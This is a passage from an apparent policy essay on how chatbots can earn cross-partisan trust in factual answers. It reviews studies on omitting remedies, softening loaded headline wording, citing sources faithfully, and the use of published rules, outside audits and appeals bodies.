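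If people reject facts because they dislike the expected remedy, as Campbell and Kay proposed, a chatbot could state the finding without mentioning a remedy. Dan Kahan and colleagues tested a related idea in 2015 with 3,000 people in the United States and England. Participants who first read about geoengineering as a response to warming were less divided over the climate evidence they read next than those who first read about cutting emissions. But the study changed the remedy rather than removing it, so it did not test whether leaving it out would help. Pairing each finding with a remedy the user likes would be another form of tailoring.

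Users lose little when a chatbot gives a finding without a recommendation. Someone who asks what is warming the planet hasn't asked what to do about it, and can always ask next. Leaving out the recommendation would also have kept the call for urgent action out of ChatGPT's climate answer. No published experiment seems to compare users' trust after a chatbot gives only the finding with their trust after it adds a recommendation, though such an experiment would be cheap to run.

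### Removing loaded wording

Chatbots could instead soften their language. *Can AI Debias the News?* (Feroz and Kunst, May 2026) reports two tests of this on opinion headlines from the liberal news channel MSNBC. One original headline read "Trump's new attack on the Civil Rights Act is a license to discriminate."

In the first experiment, OpenAI's o3-mini replaced emotional words with milder ones, so that "attack" became "criticism" and "license" became "permission". The 176 Republican participants trusted the new headlines no more than the old ones, and saw about as much bias against conservatives in them.

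In the second, the model could also change the framing. The headline described the policy as "viewed as permitting discrimination", and the text beneath it mentioned the government's aim of simplifying hiring rules. Conservatives' trust rose by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale, and liberals also trusted the reworded headlines slightly more. The improvement was largest among people with little trust in the media, so some of the bias people see comes from the text and not only from their loyalties.

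Other conservatives who compared the two versions judged 38% of the time that the rewriting had changed a factual claim. For example, it turned "is a license to discriminate" into something that unnamed people think. That change improves an opinion column, which should make clear whose opinion it is. But if a chatbot treated facts the same way, "humans are warming the planet" would become "human activity is viewed as warming the planet". Developers who soften language should therefore check separately whether the claims have changed.

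Feroz and Kunst also had six AI models simulate the participants. All six wrongly predicted that replacing words would raise trust. For the second experiment, three wrongly predicted that liberals would react badly. A developer who tested new wording only on simulated conservatives could easily adopt a change that wouldn't raise real conservatives' trust.

### Showing the sources

A chatbot can also let people check the answer themselves. Chiara Drolsbach and colleagues found in 2024 that Americans across the political spectrum trusted social media fact-checks more when a Community Note explained why a post was misleading than when they saw only a warning label. So people may accept an unwelcome verdict more readily when they can see the reasons. Most of Grok's fact-checks on X didn't name or link a source, so they could be made much easier to check.

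Sources help only if the answer matches them. Before Germany's federal election in February 2025, developers launched AI voting guides that drew on the parties' programmes. In *A Cautionary Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools* (2025), Ina Dormuth and colleagues compared two of these guides with the positions the parties had given on 38 statements for the Wahl-O-Mat, a well-known voting guide from a government agency. They report that one guide departed from the parties' positions in 25% of cases and the other in more than half.

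Some of the mismatches may have arisen because a party's programme didn't cover the exact statement. Today's models are also better at reading documents. But a voter who sees a citation is likely to assume that it supports the answer, so an unfaithful citation may create undeserved trust. The older guide guards against this simply by having the parties supply and approve their own answers.

### Published rules, audits and appeals

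Many people distrust the company behind an AI system's answer, however well the answer is worded. Institutional measures are meant to give them a reason to believe the answer without taking the company's word for it. Companies and governments have tried parts of these measures.

| Measure | Already tried | Only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Published rules | OpenAI's Model Spec; xAI's and Anthropic's published system prompts | A dated record of each change, its reason and who asked for it |
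| Outside audits | Academics have asked people from both parties to rate answers | Regular audits that a developer accepts in advance, with published results |
| Appeals | A way for federal users to report bad answers; Meta's Oversight Board, for social media posts | An independent body that rules on disputed chatbot answers |

**Published rules** give critics a standard to hold a company to, as Grok's published prompts did, but few ordinary users will read a 187-page rulebook. Nobody appears to have tested whether people who learn about such rules trust a chatbot more when it contradicts their beliefs.

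**Outside audits.** Stray and colleagues call the companies' own neutrality tests opaque. That is too harsh on Anthropic's test, which is published, but they are right that the companies didn't use human raters. Stray and colleagues have made their own 200 questions and 1,600 answers public, so an outside group could repeat the exercise whenever a company releases a new model.

An audit could test answers about values by asking equal numbers of people from each side of an issue to rate them without knowing which model wrote them. For answers about facts, supporters of both sides could choose which claims to examine, so that the list included genetically modified food and rent control as well as vaccines and global warming. Specialists would then compare the answers with the evidence. If the raters from each side voted on whether a claim was true, the audit would reward false balance.

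Because recruiting thousands of people for every new model is expensive, Stray and colleagues suggest using simulated respondents, after checking them against the ratings the team has collected from people. Feroz and Kunst's results are a good reason to do that check, and not to treat simulated partisans' ratings as final.

**Appeals.** Someone who finds a false statement about themselves can complain publicly, as Senator Blackburn did, or sue, as Robby Starbuck did. Someone who thinks an answer about crime is wrong usually has only a feedback button and no way to learn what happened next. An outside appeals body could publish the complaint, the evidence and its decision. A company under political attack could then point to that decision, much as the promise of a review by the National Academy of Sciences helped Allen Astin keep his job.

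Such a body would have to concentrate on questions that many people ask. It would also attract organised campaigns, like the letters that surgeons sent to Congress about back pain. Its rules should therefore say that complaints can prompt it to examine an answer, but only evidence can justify changing it.
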